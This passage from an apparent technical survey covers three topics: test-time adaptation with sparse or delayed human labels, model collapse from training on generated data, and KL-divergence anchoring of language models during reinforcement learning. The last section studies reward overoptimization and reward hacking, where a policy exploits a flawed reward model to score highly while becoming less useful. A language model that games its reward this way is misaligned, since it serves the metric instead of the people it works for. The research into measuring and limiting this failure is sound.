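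Labels also help little when the model is almost always wrong. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. A ResNet-50 misclassified 99.8% of them with ETA and 97.7% with WISE-ATTA, which received a label in every batch.

#### Training only when a label arrives

Huzaifa and colleagues also tried skipping all updates on batches without a label. With labels in a fifth of the batches, the average error on the renditions and sketches barely changed, from 55.7% to 55.8%, so self-training on the other four fifths had contributed almost nothing. Skipping it saves computation and gives the model fewer chances to reinforce its own errors.

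It is less clear whether a few labels can prevent collapse over a long run. The longest test here used 750,000 images, and an earlier test of that length did not reveal ETA's tendency to collapse. Running WISE-ATTA on CCC would be a much stronger test.

### Labels that arrive late

The results so far assume that a label arrives immediately. Huzaifa and colleagues also delayed each label by a fixed number of batches, with a budget of one label in every second batch. The table gives the error of WISE-ATTA and, for comparison, ETA.

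| Delay | Renditions, ResNet-50 | Renditions, transformer | Sketches, ResNet-50 | Sketches, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 43.4% | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| 50 batches | 52.9% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 67.9% |
| 100 batches | 54.0% | 57.8% | 65.2% | 71.9% |
| 200 batches | 54.6% | 70.5% | 66.2% | 93.0% |
| ETA, no labels | 54.0% | 48.8% | 64.3% | 59.4% |

Late labels were less useful with the ResNet-50, where the longest delay added about two points to the error, but they did serious harm with the transformer. On the sketches, a delay of 50 batches was enough to raise the error above the 66.8% that WISE-ATTA had without any labels. EATTA deteriorated in much the same way, reaching 89.1% error at the longest delay, so WISE-ATTA's early use of its labels was not the main cause.

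It is strange that correct labels do this, since the correct label for a sketch of a dog is the same 200 batches later. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that the model has drifted too far from its state when the label was requested. The drifted model may give the correct class a very low probability, which would make the update large, and the label's heavy weight in the loss would make it larger. Repeating the test with a smaller λ_sup for late labels would help check this. Huzaifa and colleagues propose giving more weight to recent labels, or choosing batches with the expected delay in mind.

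Even a short delay can matter in practice. A camera that records 30 images a second fills 50 batches in less than two minutes. At one label per batch, annotators would also have to supply a new label about every two seconds.

### Yes-or-no answers

People may not be able to label images that quickly. *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (Lee, Chottananurak et al., 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people took 11.7 seconds on average to choose among 50 classes, with an error rate of 12.7%. A yes-or-no comparison took 1.6 seconds, with an error rate of 0.8%. At those speeds, the camera would need about six people to supply full labels, but only one to answer yes or no.

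Lee and colleagues' method, BiTTA, therefore asks only whether the model's prediction is correct. It first runs the network several times on each image, with different random parts switched off, and averages the predictions. It then uses the images in two ways:

- For the images with the lowest average probability for the predicted class, it asks a person. A "yes" gives a reward of +1 and a "no" gives −1.
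- For the others, it gives a reward of +1 without asking if the averaged prediction and the ordinary prediction name the same class. If they disagree, the reward is zero and the image has no effect.

Training raises the probability of predictions with positive rewards and lowers the probability of those with negative ones. BiTTA also stores and reuses recent answers. The rewards assigned without asking a human are still a form of self-training, so training can reinforce a wrong prediction when the two versions agree on it.

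The training update from a "yes" shrinks as the probability of the predicted class approaches 1, but the update from a "no" does not shrink as that probability approaches 0. Repeated training on a rejected prediction could therefore keep changing the network after the probability is already low. BiTTA limits this by storing at most one batch's worth of rejections and replacing the oldest first.

Across tests on corrupted images and other kinds of shift, BiTTA's accuracy was on average 13.3 points higher than competing methods'. It also outperformed SimATTA with full labels, but the two methods also differ in how they train on the remaining images, so the result doesn't show that a yes-or-no answer is more useful than a label. For both BiTTA and WISE-ATTA, the answers came from the datasets' correct labels, so neither method was tested with human mistakes.

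A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, while a label from 1,000 classes can carry about ten. The answer carries a full bit only when the prediction is equally likely to be right or wrong. If the model is right 10% of the time, an answer carries 0.47 bits on average, and at 2%, roughly the source model's accuracy on CCC-Hard, it carries 0.14. At that accuracy, nearly every answer would be "no", which rules out only one of the 1,000 classes.

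## Keeping and adding human data when models train on generated data

The classifiers in the earlier sections generated labels for real images, whereas a generative model can produce entire training examples, such as text or pictures. Much of what people post on the web now comes from such models, and developers collect web data to train new ones. When each generation of models trains on the output of the last, quality or variety can decline, which researchers call model collapse.

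Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the term "model collapse" widely known in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. In their simplest example, the model only counts how often each item occurs in its data, without a neural network. It then generates a new dataset by drawing items at random with those frequencies, and the next model counts the items in that dataset. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this example further.

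### Why rare cases disappear first

Suppose the original dataset has 1,000 words and one rare word appears in it once. The first model learns this frequency correctly. When it generates 1,000 words, there is a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that the rare word never appears. If it doesn't, the next model, trained on those words, gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. Over ten generations, the chance of losing the word rises to 84%. A word that starts with 100 copies is almost certain to survive all ten.

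A bell curve also narrows when its mean and standard deviation are repeatedly refitted to numbers drawn from the previous fit. With 100 numbers per generation, the average standard deviation shrinks by about 0.25% each time, which leaves 8% of the original after 1,000 generations, so extreme values disappear while typical ones remain. With 1,000 numbers per generation, 78% would be left. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, prove that this shrinkage is geometric and that larger samples slow it.

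Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, in the counting example, the expected number of generations before only one item is left grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. They argue that with as much text as the web holds, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Rare items can still disappear quickly, because a word with a single copy has a 37% chance of vanishing in the next generation whether the dataset has a thousand words or a trillion. The counting example probably exaggerates the loss, since real language models can produce sentences that aren't in their training data.

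### What developers do with the human data

Developers can replace human data with generated data, keep the original human data, or add new human data in every round. The table shows what the tenth generation would train on in each case, if every batch were as large as the original dataset.

| Human data | Training data of the tenth generation | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced | Output of the ninth model | 0% |
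| Original kept, with the latest output only | Original data and output of the ninth model | 50% |
| Original kept, with all output so far (accumulation) | Original data and output of all nine earlier models | 10% |
| New data added each round | A new human batch and output of the ninth model | 50% |

The original data act as an anchor, and new human data are fresh ground truth.

### Replacement and accumulation in linear regression

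*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacing earlier data with accumulating it, using a linear regression that can be solved exactly. Each example has an input x with d numbers and a label y = x·w* + noise, where w* is the vector of true weights and the noise has variance σ². The first model estimates w* from T real examples by least squares. It then relabels the same inputs with its own predictions plus new noise of the same variance, and the next model learns from those labels.

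Under replacement, the next model sees only the new labels. They are centered on the previous estimate, so the next estimate equals the previous one plus a new random error u:

w(n+1) = w(n) + u(n+1).

The errors are independent, so their variances add. The first model's expected squared error is σ²d/(T − d − 1), and the nth model's is n times that. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe proved this part earlier.

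Under accumulation, the next model fits n + 1 batches of labels. The first n batches already gave the estimate w(n), and the newest batch is centered on w(n) as well. The new random error therefore affects only one batch in n + 1:

w(n+1) = w(n) + u(n+1)/(n+1).

Squaring these shrinking errors and adding them gives the first model's error times 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n². This sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many generations follow.

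Accumulation also gives later models more data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues separate this effect from that of keeping the old data by analyzing a third case, in which developers discard the old data but generate a larger dataset each time, matching the size of the accumulated one. The table gives each error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Generation | Replaced | Replaced by a growing generated dataset | Accumulated |
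|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | No limit | No limit | 1.64 |

More generated data slow the growth of the error, but only keeping the old data stops it.

Accumulation stabilizes the estimate without correcting its errors. Under both regimes, a mistake in one estimate passes in full to the next, so the loop gain is 1. Accumulation makes each new batch matter less, until the estimate hardly moves. It settles near the early models' estimate, with an error 64% above the first model's, and no later generation does better than the first.

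The result also depends on errors pointing in random directions. If every batch of generated labels were off by the same amount b in the same direction, accumulation would move the estimate by b/2, then b/3, then b/4. The total shift would grow slowly but without limit, reaching 4.2b by the hundredth generation, compared with 99b under replacement. This extension of the algebra is not in the paper, but it suggests that accumulation controls random errors much better than systematic ones.

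### Experiments with text and images

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each generation, they trained a new model from scratch and used it to generate a dataset as large as the original. The table shows the loss on held-out stories, measured as the average of −log p(next token), so lower is better.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulated | Generation 4, replaced | Generation 10, replaced |
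|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not run |

Sampling at a temperature of 0.3 makes a model pick its most likely words more often than its probabilities specify. This discards rare words by design and made the damage much worse under replacement, but four generations at this temperature did no visible harm under accumulation.

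Dataset size does not explain the difference. When the researchers replaced the data with a generated dataset that grew as fast as the accumulated one, GPT-2's loss still rose to 2.18 by the fourth generation.

The small improvement under accumulation probably comes from longer training, since the fourth model trained for about four times as many steps as the first. It doesn't show that generated stories add information about the originals. The accumulation runs also lasted only about five generations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the TinyStories collection, so even the "real" data in this experiment were machine-made.

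Images gave a less favorable result. The researchers trained variational autoencoders, an older type of image generator, on photographs of celebrities' faces. Under replacement, the models eventually produced only a single face. Under accumulation, the error still rose with each generation, though much more slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. The last model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them, but it rarely generated them on its own. The average error can therefore stay moderate while less common features disappear from the output.

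### How much generated data a fixed human dataset can support

Accumulation lets the human share fall toward zero. Bertrand and colleagues studied developers who keep that share constant by combining the whole original dataset with output from the latest model only. Let λ be the number of generated items per original item. They prove that retraining is stable if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

Here ε is the distance between the real data and the best model of the chosen type. The number α measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values, and L measures how much that sharpness can change when the data change. If the model type can match the data perfectly, ε = 0 and λ must be below one half, which means generated items can make up almost a third of the mixture. If Lε/α is 0.5, the limit on their share falls to a quarter.

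The theorem also puts an upper bound on the loop gain:

λ(α + εL) / (α − λ(α + εL)).

With ε = 0 and λ = 0.25, the bound is one third, so at least two thirds of a small error in the weights disappears in every round.

The condition is sufficient for stability but considerably stricter than necessary. When ε = 0, the exact loop gain is λ/(1 + λ), which is below 1 for any finite λ. The limit of one third comes from the method of proof, and a mixture with more generated data could still be stable.

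The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a first model already close to the best one. With finite data, Bertrand and colleagues prove only that later models stay near the best one with high probability. In their setup, each model continues training from its predecessor's weights, and Schaeffer and colleagues object that they know of no frontier model trained that way.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures, and 70,000 photographs of faces. A diffusion model called EDM was stable on CIFAR-10 even with one generated picture for every original. On the faces, it was stable only with fewer than about one generated picture for every two originals. Every model deteriorated when it trained only on its own output.

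#### Fixed or new human data

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), Sina Alemohammad and colleagues compared keeping a fixed set of real images with adding new ones in every round of training. They concluded that a fixed set only delays the model's decline. According to a summary by He, Xu and Cheng in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), a modest amount of generated data could improve the final model when new real images were added, but too much made it worse.

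Bertrand and colleagues disagree that stability requires new data. In their theory, a good first model and enough of the original data are sufficient for stability. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also reject the word "delays". In the experiment with accumulated data, a standard measure of image error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. They read this as support for their own result.

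Both readings fit that curve. A fixed dataset can keep the error from growing forever, as in the regression example, but later models still end up worse than the first. New data can do more, because they contain information the original sample lacked. He and colleagues compare training on generated data from a fixed sample to bootstrapping, a statistical method that resamples existing data and cannot add information to them.

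### Whether more data still help

The sharpest disagreement concerns *Strong Model Collapse*, in which Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) ask what happens as the dataset grows, without following a chain of generations. A linear model learns from n examples with d input numbers each, and a share p of the examples are generated. The generated labels follow a slightly wrong rule, and c² is the average squared difference between the wrong rule's answers and the true ones. For large n, the error on real data is approximately

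σ²d/n + p²c².

More data reduces the first term but leaves the second unchanged. The table gives the formula's values for σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1.

| Examples | No generated data | 1% generated | 10% generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |

When 10% of the training data is generated, going from one million examples to a hundred million barely reduces the error. With 1%, the error also plateaus, but at a much lower level. Dohmatob and colleagues call any such plateau strong model collapse, even when the remaining error is very small.

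Their experiments support part of this. In small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, improvement slowed and then stopped as the generated share rose. In GPT-2 models trained on children's stories, generated text slowed improvement, but the researchers predicted a plateau without observing one. Larger models did not solve the problem. Among language models trained only on generated stories, deeper ones did better with less than 10 billion tokens of training text and worse with more than 30 billion.

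#### Different definitions

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the two sides mean different things by "collapse". They annotated 28 papers and found eight definitions. Under one, collapse is any increase in error compared with training on real data. Another requires the error to grow without limit, and others concern the loss of rare cases or a change in how error falls with more data. Rylan Schaeffer was also a lead author of the accumulation paper, so the reply comes from one side of the dispute, but the regression example supports it. By the hundredth generation, the accumulated dataset is 100 times as large as the original, and the error is 1.63 times the first model's. The error has leveled off, so there is no collapse by Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition. With 100 times as much human data, the error would have been about a hundredth of the first model's. With generated data,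 a larger dataset no longer reduces the error, which is what Dohmatob and colleagues mean by collapse.

Even a single paper can contain several definitions of collapse. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a language model on its own output. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, rose and then settled 12.5% to 50% above its starting level. Schaeffer and colleagues would not call that diverging error, but the later models also wrote text that the original model would never have produced, which counts as collapse under another of the eight definitions.

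Even once the definitions are sorted out, it is unclear how much harm to expect, because the two results also rest on different assumptions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues hold the amount of human data fixed and assume that each model adds only random error. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the gap c² stays the same no matter how much data developers collect. In practice, c² and the plateau would both fall over time if better models write more accurate data, but not if the models share a persistent bias.

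Schaeffer and colleagues predict that error will not grow without limit under realistic conditions, where generated data accumulate alongside human data and developers keep improving their filters. They expect some rare cases to disappear but leave open how many. This prediction fits the evidence from the faces better than a claim that accumulation prevents every kind of collapse.

### Adding new human data in every round

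Hardt applies the recursion from the first section to a language model. Let P* be the true probabilities of the next word and P(t) the model's probabilities after t rounds. Each new training set contains a share s of new human text, and the latest model writes the rest. With unlimited text, the next model matches this mixture exactly:

P(t+1) = sP* + (1 − s)P(t).

Subtracting P* from both sides shows that the error is multiplied by 1 − s each round. If 10% of the text is human, the loop gain is 0.9, so 35% of the starting error remains after ten rounds and less than 1% after 44.

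The human share can even fall over time and the error will still disappear, as long as the shares add up to infinity. Suppose the share starts at 10% and halves every round. The shares then add up to only 20%, and 81% of the starting error remains forever. If the share falls more slowly, to 5% in the second round, 3.3% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth, the error eventually disappears, but 47% of it is still left after 1,000 rounds.

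#### The effect of keeping old generated text

Hardt also considers developers who keep everything from earlier rounds. Each new batch is then a smaller part of the total, so the error falls much more slowly. If each later batch is as large as the original dataset and 10% human, 81% of the starting error remains after ten rounds, compared with 35% when developers discard the old generated text. After 100 rounds, 66% remains.

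Accumulating data therefore protects a good starting model from random errors but slows the correction of a bad one. Developers who can identify generated text could avoid much of this delay by keeping the old human text and discarding the old generated text.

#### What the calculation leaves out

Hardt assumes unlimited text, so the calculation leaves out the sampling error that removes rare words.

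In the counting example, suppose a rare word makes up one in 1,000 words of human text, and each dataset is 10% human, with 100 new human words and 900 generated ones. New human text brings the word back about once every ten rounds, so its loss is no longer permanent. In the long run, though, the word is missing from about two thirds of the datasets, compared with 37% of same-sized datasets written entirely by people.

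In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) repeatedly trained a GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and its own output. With generated text alone, perplexity rose from 30.9 to 208.0 over ten generations. When 10% of the text was real, perplexity never went above 34.0 and ended at 29.7. But the entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of texts fell from 3.48 to 2.21, so the predictions had become less varied even though their average quality had recovered.

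In the run without real text, perplexity improved from 30.9 to 23.0 over the first two generations, while entropy was already falling. Someone who checked only perplexity would have concluded that training on generated text was working.

In a separate run on TinyStories, Zhang also tested how hard it is to repair a model after the damage has begun. With 0.5% original data and 400 training steps, a model from the second generation reached a perplexity of 63.9, while one from the eighth reached only 123.9. With 10% original data and 1,600 steps, they reached 41.4 and 38.8, respectively. Because both the share of original data and the length of training increased, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. It does suggest that a small amount of original data works better if developers add it early.

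### How much weight to give the new data

When developers can tell human data from generated data, they can give each human item more influence in training. He and colleagues work out the best weight for a simple task, estimating an average. In each round, n new human measurements arrive and the latest model generates m more. The new estimate gives weight w to the average of the human measurements and 1 − w to the average of the generated ones. If V is the variance of the old estimate and σ² that of a single measurement, the new variance is

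w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²(V + σ²/m).

The generated measurements inherit the old estimate's error and add sampling error of their own. Repeating the calculation until V stops changing and then choosing the best w gives

w = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2,

where k = n/m is the number of human items per generated item. With equal amounts, the best weight is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Simply mixing the two datasets would give human data a weight of 0.5.

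The table compares the resulting errors with the error of an estimate that uses only the newest human batch, which counts as 1.

| Generated items per human item | Best weight on human data | Error with the best weight | Error with plain mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.270 | 0.270 | 0.524 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.502 |

Weighting human and generated data differently has little effect on the error when the dataset contains similar amounts of each. When there are ten generated items for every human one, weighting cuts the error almost in half, and the best weight on human data is 27%, about three times their share of the dataset.

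Generated data help here because the old model's output retains some information from the human data it learned from, which are no longer available. He and colleagues give one reason to rely on generated data, which is that privacy rules may prevent a company from keeping personal data. Keeping the original measurements is far better when the law allows it. After 100 rounds, an average of all the human data would have an error of 0.01 on the table's scale.

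Too little weight on human data can still cause collapse. When the task includes estimating how much the measurements vary, the error grows without limit if this weight is too small. The minimum weight is about 1% with 100 generated items per round and about 9.5% with ten.

Dohmatob and colleagues give the opposite advice, that the best weight on generated data falls to zero as the dataset grows. In their setting, the generated data come from a fixed, wrong rule and contain no information from earlier human data, so a developer with plenty of human data gains nothing from using them. By contrast, He and colleagues assume a small human batch in each round and a generator whose errors are random. Their formula covers averages and a family of standard statistical models, and it is an open question whether the same weights would suit a large language model.

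### Models that train on one another's output

A developer can control the share of generated text in one model's training data, but not what other models write. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends Bertrand and colleagues' analysis to a network of models. Each model has an amplification factor, which measures how strongly it passes on an error in the generated data it receives. The factor grows with the amount of generated data in the model's training data.

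When two models train on human data and on each other's output, the pair can be stable even if one model amplifies errors. If the first model multiplies an error by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, an error that passes through both is multiplied by 0.75, so the pair is stable. If the second factor were 0.8, the product would be 1.2, and the pair would not meet the condition for stability. Adding more human data to either model's training lowers this product.

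Wei and colleagues show that when models start with different human data, such as text from different countries, training on one another's output makes them more alike. The network can therefore reach a stable state but still lose some of the differences found in the human data.

### What human data cost

Old human data are the easiest to obtain because, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, frontier developers already hold large collections from before generated text was common. But such text describes the world as it was when people wrote it. Suppose each training set is 10% old human text, 10% new human text and 80% generated text. If the two kinds of human text disagree about something, Hardt's equation implies that the model settles exactly halfway between them, and further rounds don't move it.

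A low weight w on new data causes a similar delay. The formula from He and colleagues assumes that the truth never changes. If the truth does change, the influence of the old truth is multiplied by 1 − w each round. That influence takes three rounds to fall below a tenth when w is 0.618, but 24 rounds when w is 0.095. The weights that reduce random error most when generated data are plentiful are therefore the slowest to follow a change.

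New human data avoid this problem, but developers have to find them among a growing amount of generated text. Suppose that 90% of a web collection is generated, and that a detector recognizes 95% of the human texts but mislabels 5% of the generated ones as human. Almost a third of the texts it accepts would be generated. If a developer filled 10% of the training data with accepted texts, only about 6.8% of the training data would be human, and about half of the starting error would remain after ten rounds instead of 35%.

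A developer could also record everything a model writes and remove any matches from later training data. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies the limits of this idea in a theoretical game. A generator sees valid sentences of an unknown language and must eventually produce only new valid sentences. An adversary may mix the generator's earlier outputs, including invalid ones, into these sentences. A person may also write a sentence that the generator has already produced, so removing every match can discard real evidence.

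For some sets of possible languages, a fixed number of examples is enough, whichever language is the true one. Racca and colleagues prove that for these sets, the generator can succeed with no more examples than before if it restricts its early outputs. For some larger sets, the returning outputs make a previously achievable guarantee impossible. These are worst-case results about an adversary who chooses the order of the examples, so they don't predict how often such filtering would fail on the web. The record also covers only one model's output, while most generated text on the web comes from other companies' models.

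## Holding a language model near a reference model during reinforcement learning

A language model also learns from its own text in reinforcement learning. It writes several answers to each prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Errors can still compound if the reward function overrates a certain kind of answer, because the model then writes more answers of that kind, and they make up more of the next round's training data.

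Developers often anchor the model to a reference model, a frozen copy of it from before reinforcement learning. This anchor acts on the model's output probabilities, as PeTTA's output anchor does, rather than on its weights, as EATA's penalty does.

### The penalty and its optimum

Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a prompt, p_ref(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training maximizes

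Σ p(y) r(y) − b Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p_ref(y)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference, and b sets its price. To find the best p, define

p*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes these probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result turns the objective into

b log Z − b Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p*(y)).

The first term doesn't depend on the model. The second contains a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when p = p*, so p* is the optimum.

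Suppose one answer earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the reference model gives the rewarded answer a 1% chance. The optimal policy multiplies that answer's odds by exp(1/b). This factor is about 22,000 at b = 0.1, which raises the answer's probability to 99.6%, but only 7.4 at b = 0.5, which raises it to 6.9%.

Answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) reports that trained networks reproduced the reference's preferences within a class of tokens almost exactly when the penalty weight b was at least 0.04. Without the penalty, training could move each class's probability onto a single token. With GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt, the shift between these two outcomes occurred somewhere between b = 0.003 and b = 0.02.

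*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero probability whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but an answer can be so unlikely that it never appears in training. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the penalty for moving away from the reference therefore limits what the model can discover. Removing the penalty would not be enough to remove that limit, because the model must still produce an answer before it can earn the reward.

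### Protection against an imperfect judge

The reward often comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. The reward model is most reliable on answers like the ones people compared, but training can lead the language model to produce very different answers.

Suppose the reference model gives a good answer 10% of the time and a bad one 0.1% of the time, but the reward model scores the good answer 0.9, the bad one 1, and everything else 0. Without a penalty, the optimal policy always gives the bad answer. With a penalty weight of b = 0.1, it gives the good answer 97.2% of the time and the bad one 2.6%. At b = 0.01, the penalty is too weak, and the optimal policy gives the bad answer 99.5% of the time.

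The anchor helps here only because the reference rarely gives the bad answer. If the two starting probabilities were swapped, the penalty would reinforce the reward model's mistake. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes more generally that the penalty limits how much the model changes but not in which direction.

Keeping a model close to the reference can also fail when the reward model makes rare, enormous errors. Suppose the reward model gives a score of one million to a nonsense answer that the reference produces once in a billion tries. Raising that answer's share to 1% adds 10,000 to the average reward and only about 0.15 to the KL divergence, while the other 99% of answers need not improve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when large errors are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), some models can earn arbitrarily high reward without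 being any more useful than the reference. The reward models they measured did not seem to have such errors, but they warn that future sources of reward might.

### True quality rises, then falls

Measuring this problem requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, called the gold score, as an answer's true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preference labels, and then trained language models to score highly on the smaller ones.

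The gold score rose at first and then fell, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score followed

R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the score returns to its starting level at d = exp(α/β). In terms of KL divergence, the second point is 7.4 times as far from the initial model as the first. A model that goes that far has lost its entire improvement.

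Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gold scores for language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from the reference model.

The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, whatever the penalty weight b, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be sensitive to other training settings. Stopping early is still valuable, but it requires knowing the right distance, and in real use there is no gold score for finding it.

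Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how far a model can usefully move from its reference given the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K from the reference, the achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M. Raising K much beyond log M therefore gains nothing and risks overoptimization. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the peak score followed this pattern closely as M rose from 600 to 300,000, an increase that only about doubles log M. They selected and reweighted sampled answers instead of training a language model, so the rule still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning.

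Other work suggests that overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs. Encouraging varied output is a poor substitute for a reference model. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), an entropy bonus led to severe overoptimization in a 2.8-billion-parameter model, while a well-tuned KL penalty kept the model close to the reference.

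A small KL divergence does not guarantee safety. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small experiment on legal reasoning, accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45, although the logged divergence stayed below 0.01. If the logged value is a per-token average, as is common in training logs, the divergence over a 300-token answer would be about 2. A divergence limit taken from another study is therefore of little use unless both studies measure divergence in the same way.

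### ProRL: replacing the reference

A fixed reference can also hold back useful learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, explains that training typically stalls after a few hundred steps because the penalty eventually outweighs the reward. Prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), a method from NVIDIA, periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model in training and clears the optimizer's running averages of past gradients.

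NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes one such project, which started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that could already reason step by step. The team trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following, and used automatic checks to set the rewards. The model usually wrote 16 answers per problem, and b was only 0.0001. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours, or three weeks on 32 GPUs.

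The team split training into eight runs and tracked validation scores. Toward the end of the first run, the scores became unstable and declined. Extending the run without a reset led to a sharp drop on programming problems. When the team instead reset the reference model and continued with the same settings, scores kept improving. The team did later resets when progress leveled off, and often changed something else at the same time, such as the number of answers per problem.

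By the end, average scores had risen by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in following instructions and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came only from better formatting, since the original model had consistently put its answers in the wrong markup.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the resets. The best evidence is the change from the first run to the second, but the team also cleared the optimizer's state then. The validation set contained parts of the final benchmarks, so using it to time the resets may have raised the final scores slightly.

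The stall is puzzling because at b = 0.0001, the optimum multiplies the odds of a fully rewarded answer by exp(10,000), which is practically no limit. GRPO's method of estimating the divergence may explain it. For each token, GRPO computes p_ref/p − log(p_ref/p) − 1. If the model samples a token that is now 10,000 times less likely than under the reference model, the estimate is about 9,990. Multiplied by 0.0001, that is still about as large as the reward for a correct answer. Such tokens would be rare, but they could contribute to the sudden jumps in KL divergence that the team observed.

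*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simpler schedule for a model with 32 billion parameters, in which the reference model is replaced every 400 steps and b = 0.001.

### Moving the anchor to the learner

RDumb returns the learner to its starting point. A reference reset instead makes the current model the new reference. The model keeps everything it has learned, including errors, and can change freely again, but nothing keeps it close to the original model any more.

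*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the ideal case where every round reaches its optimum. After t rounds, the probability of answer y is proportional to p_ref(y) exp(t r(y)/b), where p_ref is the original reference. A single round with a penalty of b/t has the same optimum. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, with a 1% starting chance and b = 0.5.

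| Round | Chance of the rewarded answer | KL divergence from the newest reference | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 35.5% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 80.3% | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 96.8% | 0.12 | 4.32 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.02 | 4.56 |

The penalized divergence never exceeds 0.42, yet the model ends up where it would have with a fixed reference and b = 0.1. The model would move just as far toward a wrong answer that the reward function mistakenly accepted. ProRL therefore depends heavily on the accuracy of its automatic checks.

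The choice of which copy becomes the new anchor also matters. *ARMOR* (2026) tested a related method that trains partly on samples from an anchor model. Replacing the anchor every 80 to 160 steps gave better results than never replacing it. Starting from a model whose performance had already dropped still improved it, but starting from the same model at its peak led to a markedly higher final score.

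### Why not just weaken the penalty?

If resets only weakened the penalty, a smaller b should work equally well. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models to summarize Reddit posts, again using a large reward model as ground truth. The table shows how often the large reward model scored the trained model's summary higher than the one in the dataset.

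| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

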